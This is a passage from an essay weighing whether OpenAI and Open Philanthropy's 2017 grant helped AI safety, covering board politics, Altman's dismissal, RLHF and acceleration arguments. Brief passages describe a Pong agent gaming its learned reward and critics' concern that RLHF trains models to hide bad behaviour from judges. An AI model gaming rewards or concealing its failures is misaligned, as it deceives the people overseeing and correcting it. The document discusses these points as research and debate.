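| 1% | 73 days | 0.4 points | rises | rises |
| 2.5% | 6 months | 1 point | rises | rises |
| 15% | 3 years | 6 points | rises | rises |

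The trade stops being worthwhile once the speed-up from the grant exceeds about 18 days with the larger change in focus, or somewhere under two days with the smaller one. The two commenters could therefore have disagreed about whether a 0.1% speed-up was acceptable even if they differed only on what "5%" meant.

The bottom two rows are based on the defender's own estimate that people from the effective altruism movement who worked at OpenAI had together brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He thought the effect of the money was tiny by comparison, and that these people's presence at OpenAI was probably good overall. The grant didn't bring most of them there. But if its implied endorsement accounted for even a twentieth of their effect, the grant brought powerful AI forward by 9 to 55 days, a range that includes the 18-day limit.

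Nobody knows how much a day of preparation is worth, so these figures can't settle the question. They do show that it isn't enough for a defender to point out that $30 million is little compared with what AI companies spend now. A delay of a few weeks is small in the history of a technology, but it could still cancel a modest improvement at one company.

### What Karnofsky's years on the board changed

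Karnofsky himself defended the grant in January 2023. In the podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky*, Dwarkesh Patel (2023) asked him about the risk that some of Open Philanthropy's giving did harm, and mentioned OpenAI. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, all else being equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force. He thought it had done some good things and set important precedents, and he guessed that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks.

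He also told Patel that the grant was a separate question from whether OpenAI was good for the world, because much of its purpose was to take part in the company's decisions at a crucial early time. The published transcript garbles his ranking of the grant. As printed, he doesn't look back on it as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He may have meant that it was one of the better ones, or that it was neither among the best nor the worst. The rest of his answer fits either reading, so the sentence isn't reliable evidence of how he ranked the grant.

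His general rule was to study the possible harms of a big grant as thoroughly as was reasonable, then go ahead if the benefits still looked larger. Earlier in the interview he had described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine of them fail embarrassingly, in case the tenth was a huge success. That is a sensible way to fund research, where a failed project usually loses only the grant money. A failed grant to a company building AGI can do more damage, so critics of this one weren't satisfied with hearing that some grants fail.

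In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote down the questions it would use to judge the partnership, and planned an informal review each year and a more thorough one after three years. The easiest question was whether OpenAI would still be one of the leading AI groups, and it plainly was. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, written after the verdict of May 2026, puts the company's value at $852 billion. Open Philanthropy had picked one of the organisations that would matter most several years before most investors did.

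It also asked whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. The public evidence on this is thin. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that he wasn't sure what he could legally share, and that it is hard to show what any one director changed. Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing.

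These accounts may well be true. Directors often do their most useful work by talking a chief executive out of something, and outsiders never hear about it. But someone who had made a bad deal could say the same things. Since readers can't check the accounts, they have some reason to think better of the grant only if they trust Karnofsky and his colleagues.

Supporters did point to OpenAI's public commitment, in the summer of 2023, to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years. One forum user thought this alone showed that the grant had paid off. Another replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, as the trend in training runs suggested, OpenAI would have about 311 times as much after four years, and the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the total. Neither user had evidence that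 the board seat was the reason for the promise.

Karnofsky's critics also found a small episode suggesting that a director sees little of what happens at a company. In 2022, after he had left the board, someone asked him whether OpenAI made people sign agreements not to criticise it. He replied that he didn't know and hadn't signed one. Boards rarely read the paperwork that departing employees sign, but he had spent four years as one of the two people in charge of overseeing governance, and critics thought he could at least have asked his contacts.

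Finally, Open Philanthropy had asked how much it still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks of AI. By the end of 2020, Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left to start a competitor. Three years later, the director whom Karnofsky had invited to succeed him on the board voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky's formal voting power was greatest in early 2018. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, John Loeber worked out the board's membership over the years from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website. After Musk left in February 2018, the board had only four members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky. It then grew, and by mid-2021 Karnofsky had one vote out of nine.

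Karnofsky resigned that autumn because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother, which gave him an obvious conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had disclosed these family ties in 2017, and they had helped to connect it with OpenAI.

Helen Toner had already joined the board. OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment on 8 September, and its website kept listing Karnofsky for some weeks afterwards. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had once worked for Open Philanthropy. According to the encyclopedia article *Helen Toner*, Karnofsky invited her to replace him, and Open Philanthropy had set up her Georgetown centre with a five-year, $55 million grant.

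Loeber first thought that Karnofsky's seat was permanent and that Karnofsky had passed it on. A reader corrected him, saying the deal with Open Philanthropy had lasted only three years. Karnofsky told Patel that the seat was for "a few years". In March 2024, a participant in the forum discussion *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* also understood that Open Philanthropy had held no formal seat since Karnofsky left.

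Toner seems to have held Karnofsky's place in practice without the same backing. Karnofsky could suggest her, but the other directors had to accept her, and Open Philanthropy had no right to name her successor. The 2017 grant page doesn't mention a right to choose a successor, or any power for Karnofsky beyond his seat and his shared oversight role. Open Philanthropy had said the whole case for the grant depended on the partnership, but it did surprisingly little to make the partnership last.

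### The vote to remove Altman

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left OpenAI's board in the first seven months of 2023. The other directors couldn't agree on replacements, so six remained: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, who sat with Toner on the advisory board of a research centre on AI governance.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, the smallest possible majority of the six-member board, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They then removed Brockman from the board. In public they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

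Whether Toner's vote decided Altman's dismissal depends on who would otherwise have held her seat. If it had been empty, the other three directors who voted to remove him would still have been a majority of five. If an ally of Altman had held it, the vote would have been tied at three and he would have stayed. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the directors who left in 2023 had remained. Four votes would still have been a majority on a board of seven, so to prevent the dismissal, one extra director would have had to change someone's mind or warn Altman. On a board of eight, four votes would have been one short of a majority.

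The seat briefly mattered a great deal because it had helped give people who worried about AI the legal power to dismiss the head of the leading AI company. The day after the vote, one supporter wrote that the grant still looked like a good bet. He worried that Altman and Brockman might start a less careful laboratory, or return to OpenAI and remove the directors who cared most about safety.

Altman was back within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors had the right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and investors, many of whom wanted him back. He could credibly threaten to leave and take much of the company's talent with him, which would have left the board with little to govern.

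The directors also handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed it for the company and found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or any warning to the people who most needed to know. It concluded that they had the authority to dismiss Altman but that his conduct didn't require it. Employees complained in a letter that nobody would explain the decision. Several people in the *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* discussion thought this silence was the board's clearest mistake, since giving its reasons at once might have kept some of the staff on its side.

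If the directors had explained their decision better, it might have stood, or they might at least have won some concessions. But the balance of power had been shifting against them for years. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit for which $10 million a year was a lot of money. By 2023 it was selling a famous product and depended on billions of dollars from Microsoft. Open Philanthropy had bought its influence with a donation, and that influence was bound to shrink as OpenAI found much bigger sources of money.

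At the 2026 trial, Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, the Los Angeles Times reported. This testimony helps to show that the directors had real grounds for dismissing him. It doesn't show that the board seat worked, because the directors may have made the right decision but couldn't make it last a week.

### The reckoning since 2024

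Stephen Fowler drew the harshest conclusion from this. In a short 2024 post, he argued that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety and that anyone should have expected this, because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. He thought people who make terrible decisions without facing consequences have no reason to decide better next time. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be allowed near decisions about AI safety again, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano.

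Fowler's critics replied that he had mostly shown that OpenAI was bad, not that the grant was. Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, which is more valuable over a company that is likely to behave badly. One critic also pointed to the days after the board voted to remove Altman, when prediction markets showed a substantial chance that he would stay out. If Altman had stayed out, Fowler would hardly have called the seat's effect on governance underwhelming. So the outcome in November 2023 couldn't prove that the grant had been an obvious mistake in 2017.

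Fowler had better arguments in his replies than in his original post. He said that the grant helped OpenAI look safer than it was and encouraged people to work there. He also roughly estimated that the same money could have paid for an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years at 2017 costs, or for several years of Super Bowl advertisements about AI safety. Even if the grant did a little good, it was only worth making if it did more good than these alternatives.

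The proposed punishment found less support. Several people warned that if a funder's staff lose their careers whenever a grant turns out badly, they will stop making risky grants, including the ones worth making. Someone else suggested judging the staff by how they had treated people who disagreed with them. By this standard, a person who admits that a decision is close, listens to objections and turns out to be wrong has behaved better than one who used their influence to silence the objectors. Open Philanthropy did reasonably well on this measure, at least on paper. Its critics learned of its reasons, its doubts about OpenAI and its conflicts of interest because it published them.

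A critic writing in 2026 objected more broadly to how Open Philanthropy had distributed its money. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. He thought Open Philanthropy had followed prestige and had helped make OpenAI's approach to safety look respectable to a field that might otherwise have rejected it. He also objected to asking only what difference one donor makes, because when everyone reasons that OpenAI will get the money anyway, each can excuse a contribution they would condemn if they were deciding for the whole group.

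Others answered that MIRI was hardly a safe alternative, since it had planned for years to build a powerful AI with a small team. The critic replied that MIRI meant to solve the theory first, so if its plan failed, it would not have made AI any more powerful. This distinction is fair, because money spent on abstract mathematics may achieve nothing but is unlikely to help anyone build powerful AI first.

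Given what could be known in 2017, the grant still looks defensible as an attempt to gain influence, though not on the terms Open Philanthropy arranged. Nobody could be sure then that OpenAI would become so important or that Altman would prove so hard to dismiss. But Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to succeed, so it could foresee that OpenAI would soon stop needing its money. It could have asked for a lasting right to appoint a director, or restricted the money to safety research, which OpenAI had asked it to fund.

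Christiano, who was named in the 2017 disclosures, now has a role much like the one Karnofsky took. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported in September 2026 that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. But the foundation says he has a full seat only on its own board and its safety and security committee, and is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

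Christiano's position could be stronger than Karnofsky's, because the foundation controls the company and the committee oversees safety across both. It also doesn't depend on a donor whose money OpenAI will outgrow. OpenAI made commitments about its governance when it reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing its plans. But Christiano will face the same difficulty that defeated the directors in 2023 if he ever has to stop something that OpenAI's management, staff and investors all want to do.

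## Bringing alignment research into mainstream machine learning

Karnofsky tried to influence OpenAI from its board. Others who worried about AI went to work there, and they defend its founding by arguing that OpenAI gave alignment research the standing and resources it had badly lacked. A leading laboratory that hired alignment researchers would make the subject respectable. It could also pay them well, give them computing power and let them test their ideas on the most capable AI systems of the day, which a separate institute couldn't build.

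In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on people's judgments, because the judgments would cost too much. They therefore took no interest in the deeper problems he expected with the method. He thought the way to get their attention was to build the simple version and show where it failed.

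Some people also hoped to change the minds of everyone else at the company. A participant in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI-risk community, argued that many technical researchers get their opinions about AI's place in society from the people they have lunch with. If some of those people work on alignment, the others may start to take it seriously. Someone replied that OpenAI's impressive models could just as easily attract students who would never think about safety.

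In August 2022, Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company had roughly 100 researchers on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, together about half its staff. One alignment group worked on the products OpenAI already sold, and another looked for methods that might work on systems too advanced for people to supervise. Sutskever had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. Hilton wrote that researchers largely chose their own directions, and he expected OpenAI to welcome anyone talented enough to lead a new alignment project.

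His defense of OpenAI was narrow. He called it a great place to work on reducing the risk from AI, but thought that an extra alignment researcher there did significantly more good than an extra capabilities researcher. If he had to choose between speeding up and slowing down the capabilities work, he guessed he would slow it down, though he was very unsure. Only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce the risk of extinction.

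Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reviewed a draft of the post. Some readers weren't convinced by it. One estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten full-time people working on alignment, because he thought much of the work Hilton counted was aimed at improving the products. The most important work in dispute was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of which of its outputs is better.

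### How RLHF works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. This works well in a game that keeps score, but it is much harder to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table properly. An agent trained on a bad formula may earn a high reward while doing something nobody wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's choices. Their method repeats four steps:

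1. The agent acts in a simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls them equal.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving a score to each moment of a clip.
4. The agent trains to get high scores from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

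The reward model turns scores into predictions with a formula much like the one that rates chess players. If clip A has a total score of *a* and clip B a total score of *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is

*P* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. People sometimes make mistakes, so the researchers also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

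The method needed little human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, without anyone having to define one, from 900 comparisons that took one of the researchers less than an hour. On standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and the results were mixed; in Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level.

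In some tests, a program that knew the true score stood in for the human judges. When the program made all its comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept rallies going endlessly. The agent earned high reward from the reward model despite playing badly. This failure was a harmless example of what alignment researchers fear from powerful systems, and it suggested that the judging has to continue as the agent learns.

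A university could have paid for these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the American minimum wage. The 2017 result therefore doesn't show that alignment research needed OpenAI's computers, though the research may have needed OpenAI's salaries, its engineers, and managers who thought the project worth doing. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration.

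### InstructGPT

The case for OpenAI is stronger for its later work on getting models to follow instructions. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train it to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

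About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A reward model learned from the rankings, and the language model learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred a full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When asked to use only a text the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

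This final stage of training took 60 units of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. An independent institute might have been able to afford this stage, but it couldn't have trained GPT-3. It would also have lacked the customers whose requests supplied most of the material. Ouyang and colleagues considered this link to real use one of the main benefits, because earlier alignment research had stuck to theory or small artificial problems.

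The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that their contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more toxic text when told to be toxic, so a model that follows instructions better isn't necessarily safer. The researchers also acknowledged that work on current models doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

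As of 2026, developers of chat assistants routinely use RLHF or similar methods, often with AI systems supplying some of the feedback. They combine this with training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Few alignment researchers expect RLHF alone to be enough for systems whose work people can't judge.

### How much would have happened without OpenAI

OpenAI deserves little credit for initially making alignment respectable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented AI accidents as ordinary engineering problems, came out in June 2016, when OpenAI was six months old. Its six authors included people at both Google and OpenAI.

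DeepMind also had safety researchers. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences worked there, including Jan Leike and co-founder Shane Legg. Other researchers had been training agents on people's comparisons for years, and Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was making the idea work on much harder tasks. Without OpenAI, some of the same researchers would quite likely have done something similar at DeepMind or Google.

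OpenAI's contribution to alignment work on language models is harder to replace. Christiano tried RLHF on a small language model in 2017, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined that year, then built a larger team. It finished its first project on language models in 2019, while colleagues were developing GPT-2. Few other alignment researchers worked so close to people building such models. Still, OpenAI wasn't always first. Facebook's researchers described a language model that could use a search engine, six months before OpenAI published WebGPT, which could do the same.

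Christiano thought someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and that doing it early let researchers move on to harder problems. A critic in the comments replied that this defense was self-defeating. If RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if it wasn't, he was responsible for the commercial boom it helped cause. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, so one has to compare the size of the good and bad effects.

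He is right about that, but if OpenAI brought RLHF forward by two years, alignment researchers had it two years sooner and so, potentially, did everyone with a product to sell. The defense works if researchers could use the extra time and companies mostly couldn't. That is somewhat plausible, because language models made hardly any money between 2017 and 2020. By the time they made more, companies would have had strong reasons to develop RLHF themselves.

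It is less clear how well researchers used the head start. Christiano wanted to move on to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge settle a question the judge couldn't settle alone. He expected these methods to start giving interesting results on models about a hundredth the size they turned out to need. He thinks the best argument that the early work had little effect is that researchers could have waited for someone else to do RLHF and worked on approaches suited to small models in the meantime.

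### Whether RLHF made ChatGPT sell

RLHF makes a model do what its users want, and people pay for that. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. Critics in the AI-risk community concluded that RLHF, the best-known achievement of OpenAI's alignment researchers, had started a commercial race.

Ouyang and colleagues had already reported results that gave the critics some support. They found that RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in its size, and that for their customers' tasks it was a better investment at the time than a bigger model. Defenders can't easily present RLHF as a triumph for alignment and also maintain that it had little commercial value.

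Christiano published his reply on 25 January 2023. He thought RLHF wasn't yet very important to anyone's profits, because a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good answers. He argued that ChatGPT amazed people mainly because it was free and easy to talk to, and because most of them hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

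He also disliked the idea of slowing AI by keeping it bad at following instructions. It reminded him of opposing a simpler tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. If people underestimated AI for longer, he expected progress to be more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this figure absurd, but said he could probably accept it once he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, of which $10 billion is 2% to 5%.

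They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without it. Habryka thought the difference was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, since the new money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI. He worried even more that Google and Microsoft were now racing each other.

The evidence about how much RLHF contributed to this is poor. OpenAI had sold one version of its model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later version trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, but OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two.

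Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, nicknamed Sydney, which soon became notorious for hostile replies. One writer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took the result as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough to sell. Someone else replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF didn't, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

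Another commenter suggested that RLHF matters less for getting good answers than for avoiding terrible ones. This seems plausible, and large companies care a great deal about avoiding terrible answers, so Christiano probably underrated RLHF's commercial value. His argument that a company with a product to protect would soon have developed RLHF for itself was stronger. Habryka wasn't persuaded, because the only other capabilities-focused company that he knew had an RLHF programme was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

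Some critics had the more basic complaint that RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, so it will also reward a model for hiding bad behaviour. They thought this made alignment harder in the long run, because the visible failures that might have warned people would disappear first. Christiano replied that developers would otherwise cover up the same failures with cruder tricks. He also said that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and can deliberately use a judge who is easy to fool to see what a model learns to get away with.

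### The people who trained the models

During the dispute, Christiano said he thought the main argument that he and his colleagues had done harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all. That concession matters more than anything about RLHF.

Habryka and Ben Pace, who also works on LessWrong, made a broader version of this claim in a comment reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). Like Nielsen, they thought the AI-risk community had helped create the leading laboratories. They also believed it had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". Hilton's readers had noticed the same thing inside OpenAI. One wrote that employees who cared about safety had filled all sorts of jobs, including many in engineering, and that Amodei had led much of the capabilities research.

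Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the estimate mentioned earlier that such staff brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. He gave it in July 2023 while defending Open Philanthropy's grant, in reply to a question in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to* (Remmelt, 2023). He noted that his estimate was higher than those of most people he talked to, and he didn't think the capabilities work was good in itself. He still thought the staff's presence was probably good overall, because they had gained influence at OpenAI and done safety research there.

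| Who made the guess | Cause of the speed-up | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Greenblatt | Everyone at OpenAI with these motives | 6 months to 3 years |

These are all guesses, but they can be checked against each other. Christiano thought he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not the top ten, and that he had sped it up by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is a little more than four days. It would take about 40 people like him to reach the bottom of Greenblatt's range and about 250 to reach the top. Hilton counted only 145 researchers of all kinds at OpenAI in 2022, and many of them didn't share these motives.

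The low end is therefore easy to believe. The high end requires that a few people had a much larger effect than Christiano, which could be true of whoever decided to build GPT-3 or persuaded others that bigger models would keep improving. It also requires that nobody else would have done the same soon afterwards.

Greenblatt's estimate is easier to accept than his optimism. At the invented rate used earlier for the Open Philanthropy grant, this speed-up would have added between one and six percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. RLHF alone probably can't make up for that if others would have developed it within a few years. The rest of the benefit has to come from these people's influence over OpenAI, and many of them left because they had too little.

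### What the departures show

Christiano wrote in the discussion of Hilton's post that plenty of safety-minded employees had objected to decisions that sped up AI, and that these disputes were related to many of the departures. He left in early 2021 to work on theory and said the disputes were not directly why he left.

Hilton had tried to play down the departures to Anthropic. He pointed out that of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team when Amodei's group left at the end of 2020, four still worked there in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had stopped most of its interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, after Chris Olah left to help found Anthropic. Readers objected to judging the split by one team, because the people who left had worked all over the company. Hilton later said his main regret about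 the post was bringing up the split.

The departures of 2024 are harder to explain away. Sutskever resigned that May, as did Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021. OpenAI then disbanded the team they had led, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power less than a year before. Leike said publicly that safety had been losing out to new products, and he joined Anthropic. Hilton, who had already left OpenAI, looked back at his post the same month. He was less sure what the company's leaders had believed or cared about, and thought he might have overstated how good a place it was to work on reducing risk.

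So the plan mostly failed to make OpenAI careful. Alignment staff could do good research while the leadership was happy to have them, but when they disagreed with the leadership about something important, their main option was to leave.

OpenAI did much better at building up alignment research. Irving led its alignment team, then one at DeepMind, and is now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. Amanda Askell, who worked on InstructGPT, went to Anthropic. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They took what they had learned about large language models to places that needed it, and few institutes outside the big companies could have taught them as much.

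Anthropic employs many alignment researchers and uses the methods they developed at OpenAI, but it is also another company racing to build powerful AI. Defenders who count Anthropic as a success for OpenAI have to accept that it also added a competitor, which is what critics of the founding originally objected to.

It is also hard to know how OpenAI looked from the inside, because the people who worked there weren't equally free to talk. A former employee who left for DeepMind in 2019 wrote in 2021 that insiders with a negative impression, himself included, felt constrained and conflicted about saying so in public. Satisfied employees didn't have this difficulty. In November 2023, four days after the board dismissed Altman, chelseavoss (2023), whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned the writer's trust "over and over and over again". Both accounts may be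 sincere, but someone deciding in 2022 whether to take a job at OpenAI was much more likely to hear the favourable kind.

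## The claim that the race was coming anyway

Altman told Musk in 2015 that AI was coming whether or not they built it. OpenAI's defenders have repeated this argument ever since because it directly addresses the charge that OpenAI sped up AI development. If others would have built the same systems at about the same time, OpenAI barely reduced the time available to prepare.

Most critics grant that somebody would have built large language models eventually, so the dispute is about how much later. Even if defenders could prove that others would have built them just as soon, this would show only that OpenAI did no harm by speeding up development, not that it was net positive. Defenders could also claim less credit for any good that others would have done anyway.

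In a 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's Twitter thread, one reader asked whether GPT-3 was a different kind of escalation from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. A critic of OpenAI conceded that a race might have been inevitable, and that if so, founding OpenAI perhaps wasn't so bad. But unlike AlphaGo, which mastered a very hard game, GPT-3 gave investors and competitors a way to turn more money into a more generally useful product.

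### Christiano's comment

Christiano gave the most careful version of the defense in a 2022 comment under Hilton's post. A reader had asked why leaders who took the risk of extinction seriously would keep building the technology that caused it.

He replied that many people at OpenAI thought the date of dangerous AI depended mostly on better hardware and on research done elsewhere. They were also less worried about alignment than he was and more worried about conflict between countries. Above all, they expected very little useful alignment research to happen so long before AGI, even if progress slowed.

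He himself thought critics on LessWrong significantly overestimated the harm OpenAI had done so far by speeding up AI. He suspected that this harm didn't dominate the company's overall effect, which could still be good or bad depending on what else OpenAI had done.

People who quote this as a defense of OpenAI tend to leave out how much he conceded. He thought the acceleration was real and meaningful, and that OpenAI hadn't adequately considered its downsides. He also thought it was by then fairly clear that a company focused on the long-term future wouldn't release improved systems or reveal how they worked, and probably wouldn't develop them at all. He wrote that the main question left was "exactly how bad it is".

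He was also writing before ChatGPT came out, and he judged only the effects "to date". His judgment therefore doesn't cover the commercial boom that followed, although he later estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release at only a few weeks.

One unsatisfied reader pointed out that much of the progress in machine learning was happening inside OpenAI, so the company could hardly treat that progress as an outside force. Another asked why a company that cared so much about who built AI kept publishing its methods. This reader wrote that a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German bomb wouldn't have sent his centrifuge research to Germany.

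### Whether the lost time was worth much

Christiano reported two arguments he had often heard at OpenAI that acceleration was harmless or even helpful. One was that MIRI and the rest of the AI-risk community had made very little progress in ten years. On this view, alignment research advances mainly because AI improves and attracts more money and attention, so losing a month makes little direct difference. It matters more whether the world is getting better or worse at handling AI, for example because governments are becoming more capable or because China is catching up with the West.

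He thought this view was reasonable but mistaken, largely because the AI-risk community had also been growing for reasons unrelated to progress in AI. That growth matters because earlier AGI cuts off the last years of preparation, when the most people would have been working on it.

If the community doubles in size every three years whatever happens in AI, and each member does the same amount of useful work, then in any three years it does as much work as in its entire previous history. On these assumptions, if OpenAI brought AGI forward by three years, it halved the total work done before AGI, and the small output of the late 2010s would be a very poor guide to the loss.

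If the community grows only because AI keeps getting more impressive, then faster AI progress also makes it grow sooner, and reaching AGI earlier is much less harmful. Some defenders go further and think useful preparation couldn't begin until language models existed. AI progress probably explains some of the growth but not all of it, since people were joining the field before GPT-3 and many more joined after ChatGPT.

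### Hardware overhang

The other argument was about a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, unused computing power that would let AI improve suddenly once someone used it. Computing power has been getting cheaper for decades. If nobody spends much on AI in the meantime, the first company to try seriously can buy an enormous amount of computing power at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of computing power costs $100 million in 2020 and that the price halves every two years. No company will spend more than $5 billion on training one system, and any system trained with 1,600 units is dangerous. In one version of history, companies start in 2020 and quickly raise their spending to the limit. In the other, nobody starts until 2030.

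| Year | Price of one unit | Units used if companies start in 2020 | Units used if companies start in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $100 million | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | $50 million | 20 | 0 |
| 2024 | $25 million | 200 | 0 |
| 2026 | $12.5 million | 400 | 0 |
| 2028 | $6.3 million | 800 | 0 |
| 2030 | $3.1 million | 1,600 | 32 |
| 2032 | $1.6 million | 3,200 | 3,200 |

With the early start, companies reach their spending limit in 2024, and after that their computing power grows only as prices fall. The last eightfold increase before the danger point takes six years, during which people can study each system and get used to it. With the late start, the first company spends $100 million in 2030 and gets an exciting result. Two years later someone spends the full $5 billion, and computing power jumps a hundredfold, past the danger point. The late start delays dangerous AI by two years, but people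 lose almost all of their warning.

Christiano thought in hindsight that this effect was real. He guessed it did more good than all the extra safety work the community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly around 2017. A reader took this to mean that OpenAI's early capabilities research had reduced the danger. Christiano explained that he was comparing only those two effects, and that other harms, such as leaving the AI-risk community less time to grow, were larger still.

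He rejected both arguments, although he thought they had been much more plausible before GPT-3. He attributed their popularity at OpenAI largely to motivated thinking, or more realistically to selection. An argument that excuses a company's actions spreads easily among its employees, and people who don't believe it are more likely to leave. But he also distrusted the critics' judgment, saying that Yudkowsky and the LessWrong community had such a poor record on relevant AI forecasts that nobody should treat their agreement on this point as evidence.

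The example in the table assumes that the price of computing falls at the same rate whether or not AI companies are buying it, which now looks doubtful. If their spending made the price halve every 18 months, the companies that started in 2020 would reach the danger point in the middle of 2027, two and a half years sooner, and the last eightfold increase would take four and a half years instead of six. Using up spare hardware early slows later progress only if it doesn't also cause manufacturers to produce much more hardware.

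Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to explain why OpenAI should move quickly. In early 2024, newspapers reported that he was trying to raise a huge sum to expand world chip production. In a reaction collected under *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move". Scott Alexander's impression was that OpenAI was sincerely interested in safety, but only as far as it was compatible with scaling up AI as fast as possible.

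Altman's chip plans are good evidence about how seriously he took the argument, but they don't show that it was wrong in 2017, when OpenAI was mostly learning to use chips that other people had already designed and built.

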